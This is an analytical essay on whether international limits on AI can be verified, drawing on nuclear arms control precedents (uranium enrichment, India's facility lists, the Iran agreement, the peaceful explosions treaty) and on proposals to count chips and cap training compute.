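Natural uranium contains only 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. A typical light-water reactor needs 3.5 to 5 per cent, and weapons-grade uranium is typically 90 per cent or more, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics*. Enriching reactor fuel to weapons grade takes much less additional effort than these percentages suggest.

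They call this effort separative work. An enrichment plant takes in uranium (the feed) and divides it into a richer product and a poorer leftover (the tails). Each concentration x of uranium-235 has a "value", given by

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

The separative work is the value of what comes out minus the value of what went in:

work = P × V(p) + T × V(t) − F × V(f)

Here P, T and F are the masses of product, tails and feed in kilograms, and p, t and f are their concentrations. The result is in separative work units.

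One significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium is 27.8 kg enriched to 90 per cent, which contains 25 kg of uranium-235. Producing it takes about 5,360 separative work units if the tails are at 0.3 per cent throughout. The table shows how much of that work has already been done when the uranium reaches each stage of enrichment.

| Concentration of uranium-235 | Uranium needed (kg) | Work already done (units) | Share of total |
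|---|---|---|---|
| 0.711% (natural) | 6,062 | 0 | 0% |
| 4% (reactor fuel) | 673 | 3,553 | 66% |
| 20% | 126 | 4,846 | 90% |
| 60% | 42 | 5,233 | 98% |
| 90% (weapons grade) | 27.8 | 5,359 | 100% |

About two-thirds of the work of enriching natural uranium to weapons grade is done by the time it reaches reactor grade. Natural uranium has about 140 other atoms for every atom of uranium-235. At 4 per cent enrichment it has 24, so the plant has already removed most of the unwanted atoms and has far less material left to process. Assuming a different concentration of uranium-235 in the waste, or tails, would change the shares of work by a few percentage points.

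A large power reactor uses roughly 20 tonnes of fuel a year. If a government enriched that much 4 per cent uranium further, it would have about thirty significant quantities. Uranium legally becomes "highly enriched" at 20 per cent, but nine-tenths of the enrichment work is done by then, and the same kind of centrifuge can enrich it past that point. The boundary is useful because an inspector can take a sample and measure the concentration.

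### India's two lists

Even with good instruments, someone must decide which facilities inspectors may enter. India had nuclear weapons and had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In July 2005, India agreed with the United States to separate its civilian and military facilities and put the civilian ones under IAEA safeguards. The United States agreed to work to reopen nuclear trade with India.

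India's Ministry of External Affairs set out the country's plan for separating civilian and military nuclear facilities in *Implementation of the India-United States Joint Statement of July 18, 2005* (2006). The weapons programme had grown out of research on nuclear power, and the ministry described it as embedded in a "larger undifferentiated programme". With no existing division to follow, officials asked whether inspections at a facility would harm national security. They kept a facility off the civilian list if it stood within a larger strategic site, even if it normally did no strategic work. They also ruled that a reactor's connection to the public electricity grid was irrelevant, so a reactor that supplied the grid could remain closed to inspectors.

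India offered to place 14 of its 22 thermal power reactors under safeguards, counting those under construction. This would raise the safeguarded share of its thermal capacity from 19 to 65 per cent by 2014. The Arms Control Association's *Bush, Singh Advance Nuclear Deal* reports that Prime Minister Manmohan Singh had named 65 per cent before President Bush reached New Delhi, and that Washington accepted it. India kept its two fast breeder reactors off the list, arguing that they were still at the research stage. A breeder can make more plutonium than it consumes while it generates electricity.

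The ministry called the sorting of facilities into civilian and military "solely an Indian determination". India also kept the sole right to classify future reactors. According to a statement to the Parliament of India (2006), this meant the country would not be constrained in building new facilities of either kind.

Ten years later, Robertson and Carlson found in *The Three Overlapping Streams of India's Nuclear Power Programs* that the plan had produced three groups of facilities: civilian under safeguards, civilian without safeguards, and military. The relationships among these groups were not transparent. Some civilian facilities could add to India's unsafeguarded stock of weapons-usable material, even while operating under certain provisions of its agreement with the IAEA. Robertson and Carlson wanted India to give up those options and put the sensitive parts of its power industry under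 continuous safeguards.

The plan gave foreign suppliers some assurance that their fuel and reactors would stay in civilian use. It was never meant to restrain India's weapons programme, as the ministry openly acknowledged. Imported fuel for the reactors on the civilian list may even have helped that programme by leaving more of India's own uranium for its other reactors. Similarly, if a government could choose which of its data centres to list as civilian, inspectors could vouch only for those, and civilian chips bought abroad could free other chips for the army.

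### Iran's centrifuges and stockpile

The governments that negotiated the 2015 agreement with Iran did not trust its claim that its enrichment programme was civilian, so the agreement limited the programme's size as well as providing for inspections. The text annexed to the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) contains these main limits:

- 5,060 working centrifuges of the IR-1 type at Natanz for ten years;
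- enrichment to no more than 3.67 per cent for 15 years;
- a stock of no more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride at that level for 15 years;
- no enrichment at the underground site of Fordow for 15 years.

The numbers were so low because they were meant to keep Iran's stock well below what it would need for a weapon. Uranium hexafluoride is about two-thirds uranium by weight, so the 300 kg Iran was allowed contained about 203 kg of uranium. That is a little over a quarter of the roughly 740 kg of uranium enriched to 3.67 per cent that Iran would have needed to make one significant quantity at weapons grade.

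Analysts commonly estimate that an IR-1 centrifuge performs slightly less than one unit of separative work a year. At 0.9 units each, 5,060 machines could do about 4,550 units a year. Iran would have needed about 4,400 units to produce one significant quantity, even if it started with its full permitted stock and added natural uranium. That is nearly a year's work, and the other governments would have had most of that time to notice and respond, whatever Iran said the centrifuges were for.

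The number of centrifuges reliably indicates output only if the machines stay the same, so the negotiators also fixed the type. Iran could replace a broken centrifuge only with one of the same type, and could research four newer models only in ways that did not accumulate enriched uranium. SALT I had no equivalent rule for the warheads on each missile.

The IAEA would monitor Iran's output of uranium ore concentrate for 25 years and the main moving parts of its centrifuges for 20, which would make it harder to supply a secret plant. It would also use electronic seals and instruments that measure enrichment continuously. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that, early in the agreement, Iran eliminated 98 per cent of its uranium stockpile and removed more than 13,000 centrifuges, about two-thirds of its total.

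The United States withdrew from the agreement in 2018, and Iran later exceeded its limits. By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. That is more than ten significant quantities, with 98 per cent of the enrichment work towards weapons grade already done. Safeguards detected this. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* notes that inspectors were visiting Iranian facilities almost daily before Israel and the United States bombed the sites that month.

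Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency. It has since allowed visits to undamaged sites such as the Bushehr power station, but not to the bombed ones. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations in June 2026, and on 9 September voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), little is likely to follow, because Russia and China opposed the vote and can veto any action. UN sanctions had already returned in 2025. Iran says that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 and that the Council has no legal basis for further meetings or reports under it, according to the Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231* (2026).

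In November 2026 the agency reported that it could not verify the location or condition of the 60 per cent uranium. It had lost continuity of knowledge more than a year earlier, and could no longer conclude that Iran had diverted nothing. It was also worried about an enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran had declared this plant in 2025 but never let inspectors in to check the declaration, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

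Iran accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes. The Business Times notes that attacks followed IAEA findings twice within 18 months. The timing does not prove the accusation, but a government that expects inspections to help its enemies choose targets has a strong reason to keep inspectors out. Governments would have the same worry about letting foreigners into data centres that also serve their armed forces.

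### One ceiling for peaceful and military explosions

The United States and the Soviet Union could find no usable difference between civilian and military nuclear explosives. Engineers once hoped to use underground blasts for large construction projects. In 1974 the two countries signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited weapons tests above 150 kilotons (the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT) and left peaceful explosions for a separate agreement. A White House paper, *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, explains that there was "no essential distinction" between the technology of a peaceful device and that of a weapon.

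The Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty set the same size limit for peaceful explosions as for weapons tests. If the limit for peaceful explosions had been higher, either government could have tested a larger weapon and called it an excavation. According to the Federation of American Scientists, negotiations began in Moscow in October 1974 and finished in April 1976, but the treaty did not enter into force until December 1990. It covered explosions away from the declared weapons test sites and still required them to have a peaceful application.

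The treaty, which the National Academies reproduces, limited each explosion to 150 kilotons, so civilian engineers could not use a single 300-kiloton blast even for a peaceful project. It also limited the combined yield of a group of explosions to 150 kilotons, unless the arrangements allowed the parties to identify each explosion and determine its yield. In that case, the group could total up to 1,500 kilotons, though each explosion still had to stay within 150.

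Other rules limited how engineers could arrange the explosions. The *Protocol to the Treaty Between the United States of America*, as published by the Federation of American Scientists, set the minimum depth in metres at 30 times the 3.4th root of the planned yield in kilotons, or about 131 metres for a 150-kiloton explosion. A group with a planned total yield above 500 kilotons could contain no more than five explosions.

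With a single ceiling, the parties no longer needed to judge an explosion's purpose, but they still needed to measure its yield. Yield is a physical quantity that means the same thing whether the explosion digs a canal or tests a warhead. The ceiling also restricted little civilian activity, because very few civilian projects had any use for a nuclear explosion.

A single ceiling on general-purpose AI would burden civilian users much more than a ceiling on nuclear explosions does. A limit low enough to restrain an army's models would also apply to hospitals and banks, many of which would want more capable models for ordinary work. Negotiators could reduce this burden by adapting the exception for group explosions, so that civilian users could exceed part of a limit if they accepted closer measurement. This would first require a way to measure whatever the limit covers.

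## The view that general-purpose AI cannot be capped or separated

Many arms control scholars doubt that anyone could check a limit on AI without learning much else. An inspector who saw enough of a system to judge whether it broke the rules would probably also see military and commercial secrets that no government wants to share. By contrast, the United States and the Soviet Union could measure an underground explosion without learning much about the rest of each other's armed forces. Vaynman and Volpe have developed this argument most fully, and they compared it with the history of other technologies before applying it to AI.

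### What makes a technology hard to inspect

An arms control agreement has to give each side enough information to catch cheating without exposing weaknesses an enemy could exploit. In Vaynman and Volpe's theory, distinguishability determines how much inspectors need to see, and integration determines how much a country risks by letting them see it.

They judge distinguishability by four attributes:

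- **Physical characteristics.** A warship has heavy guns and armour that a merchant ship lacks.
- **Development pathways.** Some civilian and military products come from the same equipment and methods, while others need separate production lines.
- **Deployment patterns.** In the 1970s space rockets stood on open launch pads, while missiles sat in underground silos.
- **Conversion speed.** If an owner needs a long time to turn a civilian product into a weapon, other countries have time to notice.

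Vaynman and Volpe assess integration by two attributes, which they took from economists' research on inventions such as the steam engine. The first is the range and variety of a technology's uses. The second is its marginal cost, meaning the cost of making and fielding one more unit, because cheaper technologies spread further. They score the armed forces and the civilian economy separately because integration can differ between them. Armies use artillery everywhere, for example, but civilians have little use for it beyond setting off avalanches safely.

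Suppose two countries agree to limit armed drones. A factory that makes civilian drones could also make armed ones, and civilian and military production may look the same from above, so inspectors would have to go inside. There they might learn how the country would expand drone production in a war and which buildings an enemy should bomb first. They might also learn how the company builds its power systems, which would help a foreign competitor. The treaty covers none of this, but inspectors cannot avoid seeing it. The more widely a country uses a technology, the more secrets of this kind an inspector is likely to find in any one building.

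Countries can usually manage one of these problems. If military and civilian uses look alike but the technology is rare, as with uranium enrichment, a country can admit inspectors without exposing much else. If the technology is widespread but its military form is obvious, as with warships, the other side can rely on its own intelligence instead of inspections. When uses look alike and the technology is widespread, the parties need intrusive inspections, but these would expose more than they can accept. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone".

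### What happened to 24 military technologies

To test the theory, they listed every technology that states have used as a distinct weapon or weapon platform in the modern era, and found 24. They split the technologies that changed character over time into periods, which gave 29 cases. They scored each case on distinguishability and integration, then looked at whether states had reached an agreement, how the parties checked compliance, and whether negotiators had struggled with detection or disclosure. The last two columns of this table show the number of cases with each result.

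| Zone | Military use easy to tell apart | Widely used | Cases | Cases with an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | Yes | No | 2 | 2 |
| Disclosure constraint | Yes | Yes | 16 | 16 |
| Detection constraint | No | No | 6 | 3 |
| Dead zone | No | Yes | 5 | 1 |

The dead zone contains cyber weapons, motor vehicles, drones since 2006, space technology since 1970 and biotechnology since 1953. The only agreement there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections. Nuclear and chemical technology are in the detection zone, and both have agreements with intrusive inspections. The disclosure zone contains most conventional weapons. For example, the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited the tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers without inspectors, because intelligence services could tell what kind of ship a shipyard was building. Victors imposed three of the 16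 agreements in this zone on defeated countries.

Vaynman and Volpe argue that long-range missiles became easier to limit once they could be told apart from space rockets. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. American intelligence had found that the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force, so the United States demanded inspections of both. The Soviet Union refused and the talks failed. By the early 1970s space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known launch pads, while missiles had gone into silos. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and SALT I followed. Other scholars credit better satellites for the change. Vaynman and Volpe accept that satellites helped, but they cite a 1971 intelligence estimate that attributes the change to differences between the rockets.

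### The anti-satellite talks

Space technology moved the other way, into the dead zone. In the 1960s satellites did a few specialised jobs, and American analysts were confident that they could identify a Soviet satellite carrying nuclear weapons. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bans such weapons from orbit, has no verification provisions. During the 1970s, however, the United States and the Soviet Union both built spacecraft that could manoeuvre and dock, and a craft that can dock with a satellite can either repair or wreck it. Meanwhile, armies, shipping companies and surveyors came to depend on satellites.

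The United States and the Soviet Union tried to ban anti-satellite weapons three times between 1978 and 1989, and failed each time. In the first round, the Soviet delegation repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle. The Americans replied that the shuttle was civilian, but they could not devise a way for the Soviets to verify this. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, because some spacecraft built for other missions could attack satellites. It said inspections might resolve some doubts but could disclose information that would create "an unacceptable risk".

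This is the best evidence for the theory because the same two governments signed other arms treaties around the same time, SALT II in 1979 and the INF Treaty in 1987. Their hostility therefore cannot fully explain why they failed to agree on satellites. But the Reagan administration had another reason to stress the difficulty of verification. It was developing its own anti-satellite missile, which the US Air Force used to destroy a satellite in 1985.

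### How far 29 cases can carry the argument

Vaynman and Volpe rate 23 of the 29 cases as strong support for their theory, one as moderate, five as neutral and none as evidence against it. This is weaker evidence than it appears, partly because they predict only "modest" prospects in the two middle zones, where either result can fit. They count the nuclear agreements as strong support because states overcame the detection problem, but they also count the failed missile freeze of 1964 as strong support because states did not overcome it. They also scored the cases themselves. They used a published codebook, but scholars who know how a negotiation ended may find it hard to keep that knowledge from influencing how they score the technology.

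The cases are stronger evidence that distinguishability matters than that integration does. States reached some kind of agreement in all 18 cases where the military use was easy to identify, but in only four of the 11 where it was not. Those four agreements came from three of the six cases involving niche technologies and one of the five involving widespread ones. If integration made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 35 per cent of the time.

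Even that gap depends on one disputable choice. Vaynman and Volpe give chemical technology and modern biotechnology the same scores, rating both as rare in armies, common in industry, and hard to distinguish between military and civilian uses. Yet they put chemical technology in the detection zone and biotechnology in the dead zone. If chemical technology were moved to the dead zone, that zone would have two agreements in six cases, including the Chemical Weapons Convention with its inspections of private industry. The detection zone would have two in five, so the gap would almost disappear. If biotechnology were moved to the detection zone instead, the dead zone would have no agreements.

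The second arrangement may be the better guide to AI. Armies keep chemical and biological weapons in specialised units, but they are putting AI into many kinds of equipment, as they did with motor vehicles and satellites. No agreement covers any of the four technologies that are common in both armies and civilian life and whose military and civilian versions are hard to tell apart. But four cases are very few, and they do not all lack agreements for the same reason. It isn't clear, for example, that any two countries would have gained much from limiting lorries.

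Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that the balance of power, domestic politics and doubts about enforcement also affect arms control. They claim only that technology has a separate effect when everything else is equal. With so few cases, it is hard to find ones that differ only in technology.

### Their forecast for AI

In 2023 Vaynman and Volpe predicted that AI would fall in the dead zone, and that attempts to control it would meet "insurmountable challenges". They expected military systems to look like civilian ones, with any sign of their purpose hidden in the source code, so inspectors would need access to a system's inner workings. Governments would refuse, because AI would be part of so many weapons and products that even a limited inspection of one could expose others. They suggested that states might do better to regulate how others use such technologies than to limit what they own,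 even though violations would be discovered only after the damage was done.

General-purpose models make military AI harder to distinguish from civilian AI. The code that trains a hospital's model may be nearly identical to the code that trains an army's. Much of the difference between the two models lies in their billions of weights, which engineers cannot read as they would read a program.

The two scholars returned to the subject in a collection of papers, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). They still place AI in the dead zone, but now propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to get it out. The cartel would enforce standards that make military systems visibly different, using, for example, special hardware or watermarks that others can verify. Companies would join to win government contracts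 at better prices and avoid exclusion from valuable markets.

This proposal weakens the claim that military and civilian AI can never be separated, since it assumes that a technology can leave the dead zone. None of the 29 cases shows a technology doing so. Military and civilian rockets did become easier to tell apart, but they were never widespread enough to be in the dead zone. They diverged because armies wanted missiles that could survive an attack and space agencies wanted to lift heavier loads, not because of arms control. No similar pressure is making military and civilian AI easier to tell apart. A better precedent is the Soviet promise in SALT II to make some tanker aircraft visibly different from bombers. An army would have to deliberately accept a similar handicap and give up some of the benefit of using cheap commercial models.

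### Objections to the nuclear comparison

Horowitz and Kahn (2025) reach similar conclusions without this theory. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, they argue that AI is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon. Armies may put AI in weapons, but Horowitz and Kahn expect most uses to be either commercial or in military tasks such as helping staff make decisions.

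Proponents of this view also point out that a nuclear bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, which suppliers can withhold, whereas AI has no ingredient that a group of states could keep from everyone else. Chips come closest, but proponents expect smuggling, Chinese competition and more efficient methods to erode any control over them. Once a model exists, its owner usually profits by making it widely available.

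The last difference Horowitz and Kahn draw between nuclear weapons and AI is in how their value depends on quality. Even one crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, so it makes sense to ask whether a country has the bomb. AI's value rises gradually with its quality, like that of electricity or the combustion engine. Horowitz and Kahn allow that a future superintelligence, far more capable than people, might change this, but they regard the idea as unproven.

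These points are strong arguments against trying to divide the world into countries with AI and countries without it, but weaker arguments against a numerical limit among countries that already have it. Horowitz and Kahn's own list of technologies whose value grows gradually includes aircraft carriers, which the naval treaties capped by tonnage. A cap requires only a unit that the parties can measure, not a sharp threshold in value. Horowitz and Kahn would prefer that governments adapt the bodies that already regulate medicines, aviation and telecommunications, and they think pursuing an "IAEA for AI" diverts effort from that work.

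Panda and LaRoche, in a September 2026 essay for *Foreign Affairs*, agree that inspectors can track and account for nuclear material far better than the components of AI. They add that governments built nuclear weapons and still control them tightly, while private companies build most advanced AI, under commercial pressure and faster than governments can regulate. A company can also give millions of people access to a new model in a day. Two experts quoted in War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* find nothing comparable with nuclear weapons.

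Panda and LaRoche's most distinctive argument is that people who want to copy the nuclear system overrate it. In 1963 Kennedy feared that there would be 15 to 25 nuclear powers within a decade, and today there are nine. That low number owes much to causes other than the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their programmes under heavy American pressure, which combined offers of protection and trade with threats to end military support. The cost deterred Sweden and Switzerland. South Africa built six warheads and dismantled them as apartheid ended. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea built the bomb because they wanted it badly enough to withstand the pressure.

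Panda and LaRoche are equally doubtful that hotlines and treaties prevented nuclear war. During the Cuban missile crisis, American officials planned an invasion without knowing how many Soviet nuclear weapons were on the island, and a Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo. Luck is part of the reason nuclear war was avoided. The system is also in poor condition now. The treaty's 2026 review conference ended without an agreed document, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), which says a return to superpower-era treaties is unlikely to work with three nuclear peers.

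This history undermines any argument that AI limits will work because nuclear limits did, but it also weakens the argument that AI limits are hopeless. If pressure from powerful states achieved much of what people credit to inspectors, imperfect inspection of AI may matter less than the theory of the dead zone implies, provided that some powerful state is willing to apply pressure. Panda and LaRoche think AI needs its own system, and that governments should not wait for a disaster on the scale of Hiroshima before building it. In a podcast episode, *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026), they argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building any international framework.

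### Denying rivals the inputs

Dodge and Hochberg want no agreement at all. In their July 2026 essay, they call it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that states can count and cap. The same model can draft a legal brief, write fraudulent emails and help design a protein, and an inspector would find the same inventory in each case. They argue that countries compete over chips, factories, engineers and electricity, so the United States should deny these to its rivals wherever it can.

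Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, largely wrote the section that uses the phrase "count-and-cap", according to a disclosure in the essay. The ideas came from a conversation between Claude and one of the essay's authors, and the authors edited the text. That doesn't make the argument wrong, and other parts of the essay also call verification impossible. But the section needs checking, and its opening claim does not hold up well. The section attributes count-and-cap thinking to both the American and the Chinese AI plans of July 2025, then describes the American government as removing rules to win a race.

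A larger difficulty is that denial also depends on tracking. Dodge and Hochberg consider chips, weights and talent unsuitable for inspections or ceilings, yet they propose strict controls on chips, including those buyers already have, and on cloud access, software and skilled workers. They concede that current controls are being evaded. In 2025, Singapore charged three men with misrepresenting the destination of servers containing restricted chips. Reuters reviewed Chinese tender documents and found at least 11 organisations seeking to use restricted chips through cloud services. To close these routes, a government would need to know a good deal about where advanced chips are, and it would need the same information to check a limit on them.

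Denial has one practical advantage over a treaty, which is that the United States can start without China's consent and even partial success slows a rival down. This advantage may not last, since the essay cites estimates that the chokepoints will lose half their effectiveness in five to ten years.

### Impossible, or merely unwelcome

Dodge and Hochberg argue that a limit on AI would fail because nobody could verify it. They also argue that the United States should not want one, because it is ahead and a limit would slow it down while China cheated. Better inspection methods would overcome the first objection but only part of the second, because the leading country could lose its advantage even under a limit that both countries obeyed. The second objection also depends on who is ahead, so an American government that expected to fall behind might see more merit in a limit.

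Vaynman and Volpe argue only that limits are infeasible. They say cooperation over dead-zone technologies could fail even when both sides would benefit from restraint. Horowitz and Kahn object to a nuclear-style system partly on practical grounds and partly because they think the effort would do more good elsewhere.

Feasibility depends partly on desirability, however, because how much verification a government demands depends on how much it wants the agreement and how much it fears being cheated. States signed the Outer Space Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention without inspections, so agreement is sometimes possible without verification, though the result may be a bad agreement. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly ran a very large biological weapons programme, the kind of outcome Dodge and Hochberg fear.

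### Whether AI is one technology

The main reply to Vaynman and Volpe is that they score "AI" as a single thing, when a treaty could limit one part. Their list of 24 technologies leaves out components such as microprocessors, enabling technologies such as electricity, support functions such as communications, and manufacturing methods. They believe most of these would have fallen in the dead zone. They know of no international agreements that limit them, which they attribute largely to how little states would have gained from such limits. Their cases therefore cannot show whether a limit on chips would fail.

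The exclusion also affects their forecast, because Vaynman and Volpe describe AI as an enabling technology for numerous other capabilities, which is close to how they describe what they left out. Their prediction may still be right, but it applies the theory to a kind of technology they did not test it on.

The result also depends on what is scored. The nuclear score measured the capacity to produce material for bombs, which was found to be rare and isolated. If it had covered everything that uses radioactivity, including hospital scanners and smoke detectors, nuclear technology would have looked far more widespread. The equivalent choice for AI might be to score the advanced chips that train and run the largest models. These chips are physical objects made in a small number of factories, and an inspector could in principle count them without reading any model's weights.

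Chips would still fall into the dead zone under some rules. The same chip can serve a bank or an army, and it may sit in a data centre full of other customers' secrets. If a treaty allowed civilian use and banned military use, inspectors would face all the problems that Vaynman and Volpe describe. A limit on the total number of chips, whatever their purpose, would work more like the 150-kiloton ceiling on nuclear explosions, because inspectors would not need to tell the two uses apart. They would still have to find and count the chips without learning too much about what the owners do with them. The forecast is therefore much stronger evidence against civilian-military separation than against a cap on a physical input.

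## The view that chips and computation can be counted

For several years, researchers have been drafting caps on chips or computation that would apply to both civilian and military users. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) took some of its principles from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) divided existing proposals into those that restrict access to computing power, such as export controls and licences, and those that restrict how the hardware can operate.

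The most detailed draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that fears human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban large training runs, keep a register of AI chips and restrict some research, possibly for decades. They accept that no government currently wants this.

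Other researchers ask only whether states could check a limit on computation, without saying what the limit should be. Baker first looked for an answer in nuclear history. Two years later, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) examined the technology in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* and concluded that states could eventually become confident in their checks, though many of the necessary devices do not exist yet.

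### Why chips are easier to find than models

Unlike a model file, a chip is an object that somebody has to manufacture, ship, house and power. Few companies can make advanced ones. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines used to print them. Two or three firms dominate the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips also need. China is developing its own supply chain, so this concentration may not last.

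Large training runs need many of these chips working together, which makes the data centres that house them conspicuous. The usual unit of comparison is Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find a data centre with 100,000 H100s from its size and electricity use, and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect that finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

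Baker compared the likely difficulties of checking AI chips with those that governments had already overcome in nuclear arms control. Governments would have to reveal where their data centres are, but nearly all of them have revealed their civilian nuclear facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. Inspections would cost money and interrupt work. Baker roughly calculated that the direct cost would be about as much as nuclear safeguards or less, provided the rules covered only large-scale training in data centres.

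He also worries that AI has no tradition of inspection to build on. He recommends starting with a limited system and expanding it, as governments did with nuclear safeguards, which first covered only research reactors. But the early safeguards repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, and Iraq nearly built a bomb despite inspections before governments strengthened the safeguards. An AI agreement that started with weak checks would also need luck to get through its early failures.

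Baker's optimism also depends on preparations, above all a secure way to inspect a chip without exposing its data. As of November 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on the security mechanisms needed to monitor chips remotely. Baker also concedes that governments currently worry less about AI's dangers than about nuclear weapons, so they may refuse burdens that they accepted in the nuclear case.

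### From chips to operations

The amount of computation in a training run depends on four quantities:

training compute = number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation × time

Speed is the largest number of operations a chip can perform per second. An H100 can perform about 10^15, or a thousand trillion, at the 16-bit precision often used as a standard. Utilisation is the share of that speed the run achieves. It is always below 100 per cent, partly because chips have to wait for data from memory and from each other.

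At 40 per cent utilisation, an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or about 3.5 × 10^21 in a hundred days (8.64 million seconds). A run of 10^26 FLOP would therefore need about 29,000 chips to finish in that time. The table shows the same calculation for the thresholds in the MIRI draft and in existing laws.

| Training compute (FLOP) | H100s needed for 100 days | Rule that uses this number |
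|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 3 | Draft treaty: approval and monitoring |
| 10^23 | 29 | Draft treaty: ban on further training of older models |
| 10^24 | 290 | Draft treaty: ban on training |
| 10^25 | 2,900 | EU AI Act: extra duties |
| 10^26 | 29,000 | California and New York: extra duties |

Chips and time are interchangeable in this formula, so 58,000 H100s could finish the largest run in 50 days. An inspector who knows only the number of chips and the dates also has to estimate utilisation. If utilisation could be anywhere between 30 and 50 per cent, 29,000 chips running for 100 days could have performed from 0.75 × 10^26 to 1.25 × 10^26 operations, and the inspector could not tell whether the run had crossed a threshold of 10^26.

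Numerical precision is another problem, because an H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, and developers can train models with either. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP with 8-bit numbers and 50 per cent utilisation. With 16-bit numbers and 40 per cent utilisation, the same chips would need about 18 days.

Their draft therefore includes a counting rule. Parties would calculate two totals, one with the operations converted to their 16-bit equivalent and one with every operation counted in the format used, and report the higher. An 8-bit operation would count in full, even though it does less work than a 16-bit one. The rule is a little arbitrary, like New START's bomber rule, but both sides could apply it in the same way.

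### The limits in the draft treaty

The draft sets its main ban at 10^24 FLOP. Many existing models used more than this in training, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose the number because they think models below it are safe with current methods, and because it leaves some room for those methods to improve. They say nobody knows what amount of training would be dangerous. They would prefer to limit abilities directly, but these are too hard to predict before training.

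Between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Developers have published the weights of many of these models, so a treaty could not stop people from using those models. The draft instead bans further training of older models above 10^23 FLOP, to prevent anyone from improving them substantially.

Before a run of between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to report it, estimate the total computation, and provide supervised access to all the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The developer could use only training methods on an approved list. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would not need permission.

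The draft also requires governments to declare any group of linked chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025. Governments would have 120 days to move these groups into declared facilities and submit a register listing the chips' location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips. A broken chip would still count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction, much as a missile canister counted as a missile under New START even when nobody knew whether it was empty.

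Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips because individuals rarely own that many, and because 16 chips would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP even under favourable assumptions. But they expect foreign intelligence agencies to find only much larger sites. To find smaller ones, each government would have to search its own territory using sales records, interviews and police powers, with international inspectors watching, so the other side would be relying on the government it was trying to check. A limit of 10^26 FLOP would depend less on that government's cooperation, since a run of that size normally needs a data centre that foreign intelligence can probably find.

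The low thresholds would also affect many civilians. A hospital in France, for example, could reach 10^22 FLOP with 16 H100s in a week or two, and would then need permission from two foreign governments. The draft cites the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear weapons tests as a precedent, but that limit hardly affected civilians. To reduce the burden, the draft allows exemptions for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other activities considered safe, some of which could exceed 10^24 FLOP under supervision. These exemptions make purpose matter again, because somebody has to decide whether a large run described as medical really is.

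### Numbers already in law

Several laws already contain compute thresholds, but none limits how much computation a developer may use. Under the European Union's AI Act (2024), a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities". Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The developer can dispute the presumption, and the Commission can apply the same duties to a model below the threshold.

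California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) and New York's RAISE Act require large developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. California's total includes any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer, so it can keep rising after the original training run. In all three places, a developer can lawfully train a model with ten times the threshold amount of computation if it meets the duties that apply.

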